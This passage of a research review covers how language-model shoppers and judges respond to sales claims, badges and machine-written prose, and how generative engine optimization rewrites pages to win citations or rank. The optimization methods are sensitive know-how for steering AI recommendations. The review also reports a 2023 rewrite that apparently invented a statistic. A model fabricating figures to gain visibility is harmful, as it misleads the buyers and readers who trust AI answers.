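Here δ is the pull of the claim and λ is the model's sensitivity to price. Suppose a claim has a pull of 3 in two models, which gives each a pick rate of 95% at equal prices. If each percentage point of premium lowers the log-odds by 0.2 in the first model and by 1 in the second, the claim's price-equivalent is 15% in the first and 3% in the second, even though its pull is the same in both.

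To measure sensitivity to price, Buecheler and colleagues offered each model two identical products, neither with a claim, at different prices.

| Model | Picks the dearer of two identical products at +10% | Best seller, 10,000 customers | #1 best seller, 100,000 customers | Expert approval | Low stock | Keep/return wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1% | 12.9% | 21.4% | 19.8% | 1.6% | 22.3% |
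| GPT-4o mini | 35% | 10.4% | 14.0% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| Claude Sonnet | 1% | 1.8% | 8.0% | 1.6% | 0 or less | 7.6% |
| Claude Haiku | 18% | 9.8% | 8.7% | 4.0% | 0.0% | 9.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0% | 13.4% | 15.1% | 14.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Nova Micro | 44% | above 110% | above 110% | 1.9% | 1.2% | above 110% |
| Jev | 0% | 2.0% | 15.4% | 1.5% | 0.3% | 0.0% |

*Price-equivalents for headphones, from Buecheler and colleagues.*

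Amazon's Nova Micro kept choosing the best seller at more than twice the price, a premium above 110%. That premium is weak evidence of how strongly the claim affected its choices, because the model responded so little to price. It chose the more expensive of two identical products 44% of the time, whether the difference was 10% or 80%. At equal prices, Nova Micro chose the headphones with expert approval 89% of the time, but a premium of about 2% canceled that preference. The 2% estimate is uncertain, with a 95% interval that reaches 26%.

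Buecheler and colleagues attribute Claude Sonnet's low value for expert approval to a steep response to price, since it still chose the recommended product 75% of the time at equal prices. But without any claim, GPT-4o switched away from the more expensive of two identical products at least as readily, and it valued expert approval at 19.8%. Price sensitivity without a claim therefore can't explain the difference between the two models. Part of the difference must come from the claim having a weaker effect on Claude Sonnet, since GPT-4o chose the recommended product every time at equal prices.

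Another part may come from how a claim changes the response to price. In GPT-4o, each extra percentage point of premium lowered the log-odds by about 1.1 with no claim, by 0.3 when one product was a best seller, and by 0.1 with the keep/return wording. A single value of λ therefore doesn't describe even one model. When a claim is present, price seems to be one factor among several in GPT-4o's choices instead of the deciding one.

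Low-stock warnings were worth little with any of these models. At equal prices, GPT-4o mini chose the product with the warning 88% of the time, but it switched away after a small price rise. Claude Sonnet chose that product only 19% of the time, so with Claude the warning was a drawback.

Jev, from TypeSafe AI, returns a probability for each option instead of writing an answer. When prices were equal, it also chose several products every time despite valuing them very differently, so the ceiling on pick rates isn't limited to models that write text. But its values depended heavily on the input format. Giving it the same product details as structured data raised the value of the best-seller claim from 2.0% to 10.8%.

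### Claims in a more realistic shop

Matched pairs make a claim's effect easy to measure, but products in a shop usually differ in other ways. Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, had agents based on 17 models visit two product pages in a simulated online store and put the better product in the cart. Software inserted one of ten sentences below the title of one product. In some trials the products differed in price and rating. In others they had the same rating, and in some of those they also had the same price.

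| Chooser | Ordinary pairs | Equal ratings | Equal ratings and prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +37 | +44 | +56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +31 | +37 | +56 |
| GPT-4o | +31 | +34 | +62 |
| GPT-5 | +13 | +22 | +53 |
| o3 | +8 | +19 | +48 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +1 | +2 | +10 |
| People | +10 | not tested | not tested |

*Average effect of the added sentences on the choice, in percentage points, from Cherep and colleagues.*

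The added sentences mattered most when the products had the same ratings and prices. GPT-5 responded to them about four times as strongly in fully matched pairs as in ordinary ones. An experiment with identical products can therefore greatly overstate how often a claim would decide a sale in a shop where products differ.

Across models, the most effective sentence called the product the top pick of Wirecutter, a product-review site. A "Buy 1 Get 1 Free" offer came second and a best-seller claim third. A free item makes the deal better, so a shopper should respond to it. The averages in the table include this offer, as well as free shipping and a warning that the buyer can't return the product, so they don't measure bias alone.

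The added sentences had almost no effect when the agent was told that its user distrusted expert recommendations. When it was told that the user valued such recommendations, it followed the added sentence almost every time, largely regardless of price and rating.

Cherep and colleagues conclude that the agents are more strongly biased than people, based on 30 participants who made 50 choices each. But the participants also responded little to price and ratings (9 and 5 points, neither statistically significant), and choosing a higher-rated product more consistently than they did is not a fault. They may have cared about other features or put little effort into choices with nothing at stake, either of which would weaken their response to every cue, including useful ones.

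In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) showed agents a page with eight real products and randomly varied the prices, ratings, positions and badges ("Overall Pick", "Sponsored" or "Only X Remaining"). For a product otherwise chosen 10% of the time, an "Overall Pick" badge raised the rate to 24% with Claude Sonnet 4, 20% with GPT-4.1 and 43% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The "Sponsored" badge lowered it to about 8% or 9%. The low-stock badge had no clear effect on two of the models and made the third less likely to choose the product.

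The researchers estimated how strongly each model responded to a badge and to the logarithm of the price. This also yields a price-equivalent:

price-equivalent = exp(badge effect / price effect) − 1

For Claude Sonnet 4, the badge effect was 1.060 and the price effect, ignoring its minus sign, was 1.623. Dividing the first by the second gives 0.653, so the badge's value was exp(0.653) − 1, or 92%. The badge's value was 65% for GPT-4.1 and 138% for Gemini.

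These values are several times the 20% measured for expert approval with GPT-4o. One reason may be that the badge appears to come from the shop, while a seller can write anything in a description. Another is that the eight products differed in many ways, so price mattered less. When a product with a small share became 10% more expensive, its sales fell by roughly 14% to 19%, whereas in the experiment by Buecheler and colleagues, GPT-4o almost never chose the more expensive of two identical products, even when it cost only 2% more. A price-equivalent describes a claim in a particular setting, so a seller couldn't simply add 92% to the price in another shop.

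### Earlier evidence on marketing language

Filandrianos, Dimitriou and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Beware*, found that models respond differently to claims of popularity than to claims of scarcity. They gave six models lists of ten products, such as coffee machines, and asked for suggestions. A Claude model had first rewritten one product's description to include a marketing technique and paraphrased the others so that the first would not stand out.

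Social proof led models to recommend products more often, place them higher in the list, or both. With Claude 3.7, it significantly raised the recommendation rate of eight of the ten cameras, by an average of 22 points. Scarcity and exclusivity, both standard sales techniques, had the opposite effect. With Claude 3.5, scarcity lowered the rate of six coffee machines by an average of 13.5 points. These averages leave out products whose rates didn't change significantly, so they overstate the typical effect.

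Authority claims had no consistent effect in these tests, so a vague appeal to authority may not help everywhere. Chu and Hou cite the study as evidence that authority language changes recommendations the most, but its results don't show that. The wording of the claims may explain why the two studies differ, since Chu and Hou's strongest results came from specific claims about a clinical trial.

In another test, advertising a discount without lowering the price often raised recommendations more than halving the price without saying so. With Claude 3.7, the advertised discount raised the recommendation rate of five coffee machines by 37 points on average, while the real price cut raised the rate of three by about one point. A buyer would be better off with the real cut, but the request mentioned no budget, and a model might take a low price as a sign of a simpler machine.

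The effects were weaker on real Amazon listings, which were longer and already full of marketing. Social proof raised the recommendation rates of three laptops from 12% to 30%, from 2% to 13%, and from 12% to 32%. Filandrianos and colleagues report this as a relative increase of 289%, but the rates rose by 11 to 20 percentage points.

In the same study, Mistral Large 2 responded much like the other models, although the researchers note that it is not known to have had RLHF. They take this as a sign that the effect comes from biases already in the model, not from a habit of pleasing users. This is weak evidence, because a developer's silence about RLHF doesn't mean that the model had no preference training.

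### Which responses are mistakes

The clearest bias in these experiments is GPT-4o's response to the keep/return wording. Saying that nine out of ten buyers keep a product is the same as saying that one out of ten returns it, so a buyer who pays 22% more because of the wording gets nothing extra. Even if a seller who mentions returns may be hinting at a problem, that would hardly justify the premium. Llama-3.3-70B and Jev placed no value on the difference, and GPT-4o ignored other changes of form, such as "25%" versus "1 in 4" and a rating of 4.8 out of 5 versus 9.6 out of 10.

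The response to a best-seller claim or an expert recommendation is harder to judge. Buecheler and colleagues assumed that each claim was true of its product, and they caution that a price-equivalent doesn't by itself show an irrational bias. If audio experts recommend one of two similar $130 pairs of headphones, some buyers would gladly pay $26 more for it. A recommendation from the wrong field had a low price-equivalent, which also suggests that GPT-4o was using the claim as information.

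The models were not told that the claims were true, though, and any seller can easily write one. A careful buyer would give an unsupported claim less weight than a verified one. How much less depends on how often sellers lie and whether the shop checks their claims, which these experiments don't specify. Chu and Hou invented their clinical trials, but if a seller does the same, a shop that lets the claim through is as much at fault as the model that relies on it.

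In the shopping task by Tang and colleagues, adding claims of authority and popularity to a product that missed one of the user's requirements significantly reduced the models' accuracy.

Allouah and colleagues offered products that were identical except that one was rated 0.1 stars higher. Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose the higher-rated product 28.7% of the time. If a model sometimes passes over a better rating but is twice as likely to choose a product with a badge, it is not weighing the evidence well, even if each response is reasonable on its own.

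The differences between models support the same conclusion. For the same headphones and the same request, the same sentence about audio experts was worth 19.8% to GPT-4o, 8.4% to GPT-4o mini and 1.6% to Claude Sonnet. The request didn't include the buyer's budget or tastes, so several valuations might be defensible. But for any particular buyer, they can't all be right, and a shopper has no easy way to know which one an assistant is using.

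## Prose written by language models

In tests on models from 2023 and 2024, models strongly preferred products and résumés that a language model had described. People did not show the same preference when choosing products. With newer models, a machine rewrite can raise or lower a product's rank, depending on which model wrote it. Several explanations fit part of this evidence, and preference training is the least tested.

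### One product, two descriptions

*AI AI Bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2024) used 109 products from an online shop. GPT-4 reduced each human-written description to a list of features with no sales prose, and GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 wrote a new description from the list. Eight models then read the old and new descriptions, in both orders, and recommended one. For 100 scientific papers, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 wrote a new abstract from the full text, and the eight models chose between it and the original for a literature review.

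Seven of the eight models picked GPT-4's product description 79% to 96% of the time. The eighth, the small Qwen1.5-4B, was close to chance. GPT-3.5's descriptions were chosen less often, 52% to 79% of the time. The same seven models chose GPT-4's paper abstract 70% to 82% of the time.

Human research assistants, who didn't know who had written what, preferred GPT-4's product descriptions in only 28% of cases but its abstracts in 60%. Unlike the models, they could also say that they had no preference. Without those answers, the figures are 30% and 65%. People and models disagreed sharply about products, but both tended to prefer GPT-4's abstracts. GPT-4 may have written better abstracts than the scientists did. Style is also better evidence about a paper than about a product, because the abstract is a sample of the paper's own writing. Laurito and colleagues concluded that the models were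 biased about products and left the question open for papers.

The published version, *AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025), used some newer models and added 250 films described by plot summaries.

| Item | Writer | Chosen by people | Chosen by models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | GPT-4 | 36% | 89% |
| Papers | GPT-4 | 61% | 78% |
| Films | GPT-4 | 58% | 70% |
| Products | GPT-3.5 | 29% | 66% |
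| Papers | GPT-3.5 | 49% | 60% |
| Films | GPT-3.5 | 57% | 56% |

*How often people and models chose the item with the machine-written text, from Laurito and colleagues (2025).*

The human figures come from 13 research assistants, six for each kind of item. The choice of raters is unlikely to explain the 53-point gap for GPT-4's product descriptions, but the gaps of 17 points for papers and 12 points for films might well change with a different group.

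The paired texts also differed in ways other than authorship. For films, the model received only the title and year and had to recall the plot, so the two summaries could cover different events. For papers, the researchers had to request abstracts about as long as the human ones, because the models otherwise wrote two to three times as much. The product prompts did not specify a length.

A request for sales talk can't explain why the models preferred GPT-4's product descriptions. One prompt did ask for an attractive advertisement, and the resulting descriptions tended to be more overstated than the human ones. Empty praise can sway a model's choice of tool, so it could have swayed these choices too. But a second prompt asked only for a product listing, and the eight models chose GPT-4's text just as often, about 83% of the time on average. GPT-4 may still have added some praise unasked.

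The models seem to have shared a preference for GPT-4's prose, and did not simply prefer their own. When the alternative was written by a human, GPT-3.5 chose its own product descriptions at most 74% of the time but GPT-4's about 90%. Mixtral, which wrote none of the texts in the 2024 experiment, chose GPT-4's descriptions even more often than GPT-4 did.

### Rewrites by newer models

The models in those experiments are now old. *E-GEO* (2025) reports a similar test on newer ones, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Seven models rewrote product descriptions to improve the products' ranking, and the same or other models then ranked them.

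| Rewriter | Ranked by GPT-5 | Claude | Gemini | DeepSeek | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | +0.41 | +0.65 | +0.13 | +0.87 | +0.72 |
| Gemini | −0.26 | −0.26 | +0.23 | +0.59 | +1.02 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.07 | −0.22 | −0.27 | −0.05 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.40 | −0.49 | −0.44 | −0.41 | −0.07 |

*Average rank gain after rewriting, for four of the seven rewriters in E-GEO. A positive number means that the product moved up.*

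Claude's rewrites did about as well as GPT-5's, with an average gain of 0.57. GPT-4o-mini's rewrites lowered the average rank with every ranking model, which suggests that the models don't favor prose just because a machine wrote it.

The table also shows little sign that models favor their own rewrites. GPT-5's rewrites gained more with Claude, DeepSeek and Llama than with GPT-5 itself, and Gemini's gained most with Llama. Longer descriptions did no better than shorter ones, and bulleted lists explained little of the gain. Why some rewrites succeeded is unclear. The rewrites were meant to raise the product's rank, so they may have changed what the description emphasized as well as its style.

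### Résumés

Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, used 2,245 résumés that people had written before language models were in wide use. They removed the short summary at the top of each résumé and asked a model to write a new one from the rest, with a length within the middle half of the human range. The same model then compared the two summaries and chose which was stronger.

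They define self-preference bias as a difference between two probabilities:

bias = P(model picks its own summary) − P(model picks the other summary)

The model always picks one of the two summaries, so a bias of 82% means it picks its own 91% of the time and the other one 9% of the time. A bias of zero means it picks each equally often.

Eight of the nine models favored their own summaries over human ones, with a bias of 26% to 98%. After Xu and colleagues controlled statistically for features such as length, tone, grammar and overlap with the rest of the résumé, the five largest models still had a bias of 67% to 82%, while Mistral-7B had 28% and the smaller LLaMA-3.2-3B had 11.6%.

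These controls did not rule out differences in content. The choosing model saw only the two summaries, and the machine-written one drew on the whole résumé, so it could mention qualifications that the applicant had left out. Some of the human summaries were also only a few words long. A second experiment made the comparison fairer by having models revise the applicant's own summary for clarity, with instructions to preserve the experience and qualifications. Most models still preferred their revision, though usually by less, and this preference may be justified if the revision is clearer.

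Eighteen human annotators also compared the summaries without knowing their source. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA-3.3-70B consistently picked their own summary over the applicant's, even when the annotators thought the applicant's was better. This is stronger evidence of bias than the statistical controls provide, but only three annotators judged each type of comparison, on 30 pairs each.

The bias was weaker and less consistent when both summaries were machine-written. Before any controls, GPT-4o preferred its own summaries to LLaMA's by 45 points but DeepSeek's to its own by 39. With controls, DeepSeek favored its own by 12 points against GPT-4o and 15.5 against LLaMA. When the researchers used the annotators' judgments as the standard instead, no model had a statistically significant preference for its own work over another model's. As in the product experiments, most of the effect is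 between machine and human prose rather than between different models' prose.

To estimate the effect on hiring, Xu and colleagues simulated shortlists in 24 occupations. Every pool held five candidates, each entered twice, once with a summary written by a person and once with one written by the screening model. The model then picked four résumés. Those with the model's own summary were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted, with the largest advantages in fields such as sales and accounting. Wording would probably matter less among real applicants, because their qualifications differ, just as claims about products mattered less when the products differed in price and rating.

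### A model's own wrong answers

Tests on questions with known answers can separate a model's preference for its own answers from a correct judgment that they are better. Earlier studies counted how often a judge model picked its own wrong answer over a right one. But a judge that couldn't solve the question may also be unable to recognize the right answer, and may pick a wrong one regardless of its source.

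Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, therefore replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. They define self-preference as the difference:

self-preference = P(judge picks its own inferior answer) − P(judge picks another model's inferior answer)

On a multiple-choice reading test, Qwen2.5-7B gave its own wrong answers a 30% chance of winning against a better answer. It gave other models' wrong answers a chance 6.5 points higher against the same better answer, so the 30% alone doesn't show self-preference. Llama-3.1-8B had a similar result, but Llama 4 Scout still favored its own wrong answers by 6.5 points.

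The researchers repeated four earlier studies with this control, using 16 models and nine datasets. On average, 89.6% of the measured self-preference disappeared, and about half of the results were no longer statistically significant. The effect of model size reversed too, at least in one family:

| Judge | Picks its own inferior answer | Self-preference after the control |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
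| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 48.7% | −0.4 points |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 41.4% | −2.3 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.6% | +4.9 points |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 24.9% | +9.2 points |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 22.3% | +11.9 points |

*Results on AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended requests, from Roytburg and colleagues. A panel of three other models decided which answer was better.*

The smallest judges chose almost at random, so they often picked their own inferior answers but had no special preference for them. The largest judges made fewer mistakes, but a larger share of those mistakes favored their own answers. The small average effect that remains after the control therefore doesn't mean that self-preference is negligible in capable models. On open-ended requests, however, "inferior" means only that the panel preferred the other answer, so part of the remaining effect could be a legitimate difference in taste.

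A test on medical answers in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) also found self-preference. Every judge ranked its own answer more favorably than outside judges ranked that same answer. Judges favored answers from other models in their own family by about the same amount, which would make sense if they were responding to a style the family shares.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) had models judge selections of ready-made sentences instead of prose they had written. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, received the same 200 sentences, each describing an event, character, setting or style for a story. Each model repeatedly selected 20 as the most useful. All ten then scored the selections from 1 to 7 for qualities such as originality and coherence. The models' selections differed enough that a simple classifier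 could identify which model had made one 51% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

Seven of the ten models gave their own selections higher scores than others'. But models whose selections most judges scored highly naturally scored them highly too. Chae and colleagues controlled for this and for how harshly each judge scored, and left out two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores. The average self-preference was then 0.003 points. This suggests that self-preference in other studies may depend on the wording, but it is not conclusive, because choosing story elements differs from writing answers in many other ways.

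In a second experiment, each selection carried a label. The same selections scored about 0.4 points higher when labeled "your own selection" than when labeled "another language model", whether or not the label was true. A model can therefore favor work it is told is its own, even when it shows no such preference in a blind test.

### Predictable text and citations

Familiarity might explain a preference for machine prose without any recognition of its author. Language models write by choosing likely words, so their text tends to be predictable to other language models. The usual measure is perplexity:

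perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log P(wᵢ | all earlier words))

N is the number of tokens, and P is the probability that a model gives to each token, given the tokens before it. A perplexity of 14 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as it would be with 14 equally likely tokens. Lower values mean more predictable text.

Ma, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *When Content is Goliath and Algorithm is David*, studied the sources that Google's AI Overviews cite. In June 2025 they collected the AI answers and ordinary search results for 4,060 queries, covering 98,477 web pages. They took a short excerpt from each page and measured its perplexity with Gemma-2B, a small Google model. Among pages for the same query, those with lower perplexity were more likely to be cited. When perplexity was one standard deviation lower, about 9.5 units, the citation rate was 56% rather than 47%. Perplexity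 had no such relationship with a page's rank in ordinary search. Data from Microsoft's Bing in 2023 showed the same pattern.

In this observational study, the researchers compared existing pages without changing them. The results can show that cited pages are more predictable, but not that making a page more predictable would get it cited. Predictable pages may also be clearer, more conventional or more directly relevant to the query, and the model could be responding to any of these.

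Ma and colleagues also chose excerpts differently for cited and uncited pages. For most cited pages, they took the passage most similar to a sentence in the AI answer, while for uncited pages they took the passage that ordinary search had displayed. Because a model had written the AI answer, passages that resembled it were probably more predictable to begin with. A second analysis avoids this problem by matching every page, cited or not, to the same sentence of the answer. In that analysis, a fall of one standard deviation in perplexity raised the chance of a citation by about 1.6 percentage points, from an average of 4%. This figure is a better guide to the relationship than the rise from 47% to 56%.

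The researchers also gave Gemini the original excerpts in random order and asked it to answer each query with citations. Gemini again favored predictable excerpts. This makes it less likely that Google deliberately built the preference into its search product, and the random order rules out position as the explanation. But the excerpts had been chosen differently for cited and uncited pages, and their predictability had not been varied at random. An experiment would need two versions of each page with the same facts but different perplexity.

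### Whether reward models favor a model's style

Perplexity alone can't identify a particular model's style, because a stock phrase is predictable to every model. Fein and colleagues therefore measured how much more predictable an answer was to one model than to others. They first calculated a score for model m:

s(m) = log-probability of the answer under m / length of the answer in bytes

They then subtracted the median score of nine other models:

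Δs(m) = s(m) − median of s over the other models

If an answer scores −0.5 under a Llama model and its median score under the other models is −0.6, then Δs is +0.1, and the answer is more typical of that Llama model than of the rest. The reward model favors that Llama model's style if rewards tend to rise with Δs, and penalizes it if they tend to fall.

The researchers applied this measure to the same five reward models as in their other tests, using 4,800 answers to real users' prompts. The correlation between style and reward, ignoring its sign, averaged about 0.1 and reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some styles. A correlation of 0.1 accounts for roughly 1% of the variation in the ranking of rewards, and one of 0.4 for roughly 16%. Some of the correlation could reflect differences between prompts, since the researchers pooled answers to different questions.

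This is weak evidence that preference training could pass on a bias toward certain models' prose. The reward models penalized some styles and rewarded others. All the answers came from language models, so the test can't show whether reward models prefer machine prose to human prose. Fein and colleagues also couldn't test the styles of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, which don't provide the probabilities the measure needs.

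### Which explanation fits best

Better writing could explain the preference for GPT-4's abstracts, because people shared it. It is a poor explanation for the preference for GPT-4's product descriptions, unless the models noticed merits that people missed. Laurito and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, which is plausible because GPT-4 wrote from a complete list of features and its descriptions may have been more systematic than the human ones. People in general don't strongly dislike machine-written advertising. In *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025), they gave 51% of their clicks to ads written by a language model and 49% to ads written by people.

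Familiarity fits the citation data and could explain why so many models preferred GPT-4's prose. This explanation wouldn't require preference training, since base models already learn which words are likely. But familiarity can't be the whole explanation. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compares a judge's own outputs with others' at similar levels of perplexity, with a ratio above 1 indicating self-preference. Among the most predictable outputs, the ratio was still 1.48 on programming tasks, though only 1.03 on health questions.

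In the same tests, self-preference was stronger when the judge identified an output as its own, with a ratio of 1.88 on programming tasks. Recognition may therefore contribute, but a judge might also be more likely to identify an answer as its own because it rates the answer highly. Xu and colleagues attribute their résumé results to self-recognition but didn't measure it, and GPT-4o's preference for DeepSeek's summaries doesn't fit that explanation. In the medical tests, revealing who wrote each answer slightly reduced self-preference.

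*Frontier models need only one text* (2026) reports that leading models can tell from a single text whether a person or an AI wrote it. A model might use that ability to favor machine prose in general, which would fit the product results better than recognition of its own work. But a model that can identify machine prose when asked may not use that ability when choosing products.

If different developers' raters and reward models rewarded similar prose, preference training would also give their models similar stylistic preferences. Shared web text and shared instruction data would do the same, and the product experiments don't separate these causes because they used only models that had already been through instruction or preference training. Running the comparison of training stages proposed earlier on the product pairs of Laurito and colleagues could begin to separate them.

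## How authors rewrite for a model, and what happens when all do

Editing a page to suit a language model can more than double the page's share of an answer if competing pages stay the same. Most simple edits increase that share far less, and some reduce it. When competitors edit too, they mostly take visibility from one another, and an author who does nothing can fall behind.

### The first GEO experiment

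*GEO* (Aggarwal, Murahari and colleagues, 2023) gave generative engine optimization its name. The researchers built a simple answer engine that fetched the top five Google results for a query and had GPT-3.5 write an answer with citations. For each of 1,000 test queries, they picked one of the five pages at random, had GPT-3.5 edit it in nine ways, and measured how prominently the answer cited each version.

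Five of the edits changed only the wording, making the page more authoritative, simpler, more fluent, more technical or richer in unusual words. The other four added statistics, quotations, references to sources or keywords from the query.

The main measure of visibility counts the words in the sentences that cite a page and gives earlier sentences more weight:

visibility = Σ (words in sentence) × e^(−p/n)

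The sum covers the sentences that cite the page, p is a sentence's position, and n is the number of sentences in the answer. When a sentence cites several pages, they split its word count. In an answer with ten equally long sentences, the first counts about two and a half times as much as the last. The researchers scaled the scores so that the five pages add up to 100%, so an average page scores about 20%.

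| Edit | GPT-3.5 (2023) | gpt-oss-120b (2026) | Llama-3.3-70B (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add quotations | +41% | +10% | +12% |
| Add statistics | +31% | +15% | +11% |
| Improve fluency | +28% | +9% | +6% |
| Cite sources | +27% | +8% | +6% |
| Add technical terms | +18% | +7% | −3% |
| Simplify the language | +14% | +10% | +6% |
| Sound authoritative | +10% | +5% | +4% |
| Use unusual words | +6% | +1% | −3% |
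| Add keywords | −8% | +2% | +7% |

*Relative change in the edited page's visibility, calculated from the scores in Aggarwal and colleagues (first column) and Sourirajan and colleagues (the other two).*

Quotations raised the average page's share from 19.3% to 27.2%. Aggarwal and colleagues also uploaded pages to Perplexity, a commercial answer engine, where quotations raised the share from 24.1% to 29.1%.

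The figures for 2026 come from *Beyond the Vacuum* (Sourirajan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tested the same edits on newer models. Adding quotations and statistics still worked well, but the gains were only a quarter to a half as large as in 2023. The models had changed, but the instructions to the rewriter also now forbade invented quotations, sources and numbers, so some of the 2023 gains may have come from inventions. In one example from Aggarwal and colleagues, the edit to a page about robots adds "a staggering 70% increase in robotic involvement". The original sentence had no figure, and a language model made the edit, so the number may well be made up.

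### Turning an engine's choices into rules

AutoGEO, the system in *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively*, replaces hand-picked edits with rules derived from an engine's behavior. For each query, the engine writes an answer from five pages. AutoGEO gives a language model the two pages with the largest difference in visibility and identifies the more visible one. The model explains why the engine probably preferred that page and condenses the explanation into short, general rules.

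Tens of thousands of comparisons produce too many rules for one prompt, so AutoGEO splits the rules into chunks, has a model merge similar ones within each chunk, and repeats the process until one list remains. A final step removes rules that are vague or look accidental. The rules for shopping queries are to include model numbers and technical specifications, give reasons such as pros and cons, and avoid exaggeration.

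These rules are less direct evidence of an engine's preferences than they seem. In the main set-up, a Gemini model wrote the explanations even when the engine was GPT or Claude, so those explanations are one model's speculative account of another's choices. The instructions also gave "use clear headings and lists" as a sample rule, which probably helps explain why every list recommends headings. The lists for the three engines overlapped by 79% to 84%, which may partly reflect the use of the same model to write the explanations. Rewriting pages by the rules and measuring the effect provides better evidence.

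AutoGEO does this in two ways. The first puts the rules into a prompt and has a large model rewrite the page. The second trains a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, to do the job for less than 1% of the cost. The small model first learns to imitate the large one's rewrites. It then writes several versions of each page, and reinforcement learning makes the better ones more likely. The reward is:

R = z(visibility gain) + z(share of rules followed) + z(agreement with the original)

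The function z rescales each score using the average and spread within the group of versions, so that no single part dominates. The method resembles RLHF but uses the engine's choices and the derived rules instead of human ratings.

| Engine | Research questions: original | Large rewriter | Small rewriter | Shopping: original | Large rewriter | Small rewriter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 20.2% | 43.8% | 38.5% | 18.3% | 34.1% | 25.3% |
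| GPT-4o mini | 19.5% | 35.5% | 33.3% | 18.3% | 30.6% | 22.8% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 20.2% | 30.5% | 30.2% | 20.7% | 23.5% | 22.7% |

*Visibility of the target page before and after rewriting with AutoGEO.*

With Gemini as the engine, the large rewriter's pages were on average 51% more visible than pages with the best of the 2023 edits, and the small rewriter's were 21% more visible. The paper's headline gain of 35.99% is the average of these two figures.

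The rewrites mostly preserve the quality of the engine's answers with Gemini and GPT. With Claude, a score for how well the cited pages support the answer fell from 96.5 to 85.0 on research questions, so the researchers' conclusion that the rewrites preserve quality does not fully hold.

Rules from one field also carry over only partly to another. The rules for research questions and for shopping overlapped by about a third. Pages rewritten using the other field's rules still gained visibility, but less than those rewritten using their own field's rules.

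### Fifteen ways to rewrite a listing

*E-GEO* compared styles of rewriting as well as rewriting models. Its 13,746 requests average about 59 words and come from a Reddit forum where people look for durable products. One buyer wants a toaster that won't throw toast onto the floor. Each request comes with ten Amazon listings. A language model rewrites one listing without seeing the request, since a real seller wouldn't know it either, and the score is the number of places the listing moves up.

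The researchers had GPT-4.1 rewrite listings in fifteen styles and five other models rank the results. Only four styles improved the average rank, and the best, which imitated the format of a chatbot's answer, gained 0.14 places. An advertising style lost between 1.2 and 2.3 places, depending on the ranking model. A confident, assertive tone lost 1.4 places when GPT-5 ranked the results and almost nothing when Llama did. The ranking prompt included an instruction to mark down listings that looked manipulative, which probably explains part of the advertising style's loss.

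The researchers then optimized the rewriting instructions. After each batch of 100 listings, GPT-4.1 received a record of how four ranking models had ranked the rewrites and proposed better instructions. Fifteen very different sets of starting instructions gradually converged on the same advice: aim for a high rank, match what buyers are likely to ask for, include relevant keywords, make the text easy to scan and keep to the facts. The instruction to write a short story had at first lowered listings by more than four places, but after optimization its rewrites ranked within about half a place of the original listings with every model.

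One strategy therefore worked better across many products than the styles it replaced, but it was only slightly better than leaving the listing alone. The best optimized instructions gained an average of 0.29 places out of ten, and with GPT-5 as the ranking model, eleven of the fifteen lowered the rank slightly. An author would have gained more by switching rewriters, since GPT-5 gained 0.56 places with a one-sentence request. The convergence is also weaker evidence than fifteen independent discoveries would be, because GPT-4.1 proposed every revision and the shared advice may partly reflect what GPT-4.1 tends to recommend.

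### A product description before and after

Suppose a small company sells a kettle called the Harrow with this description:

> Discover the world-class Harrow kettle! With its stunning design and smart features, it might just be the best kettle you'll ever own.

The company knows several useful facts that the description leaves out, so it rewrites it:

> The Harrow is a 1.7-liter electric kettle for tea and filter coffee. It heats water to any temperature from 60 to 100 °C in steps of 5 °C and keeps it there for 30 minutes. It was our best-selling kettle last year. It beeps when the water is ready, and you can't turn the beep off.

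Each change has a different kind of evidence behind it:

| Change | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Removes "world-class" and "stunning" | Mixed. An advertising style lowered the rank of listings in *E-GEO*, but praise helped short tool descriptions in Wang's experiments. |
| Gives the capacity and temperatures | Controlled pairs. One verifiable specification raised a tool's pick rate by 28 to 40 points in Wang's experiments. |
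| Replaces "might just be" with plain statements | Controlled pairs. All six models tested by Vishwakarma and colleagues favored confident pages over heavily hedged ones. |
| Says what the kettle is for | Prompt optimization. The instructions in *E-GEO* came to favor matching likely requests, but the researchers didn't test this change alone. |
| Adds a true sales claim | Controlled pairs. GPT-4o accepted a premium of 13% to 15% for a best seller in the experiments by Buecheler and colleagues. |
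| Mentions the beep | No clear benefit. Adding a balanced view slightly lowered a page's visibility with one model and raised it with another in the tests by Sourirajan and colleagues. |

The beep is there for the buyer. Nobody has tested this rewrite, and the evidence comes from different models and tasks. The company could compare the two versions by placing each in the same list of rival kettles, varying the order and using several models.

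### New facts, new style and false evidence

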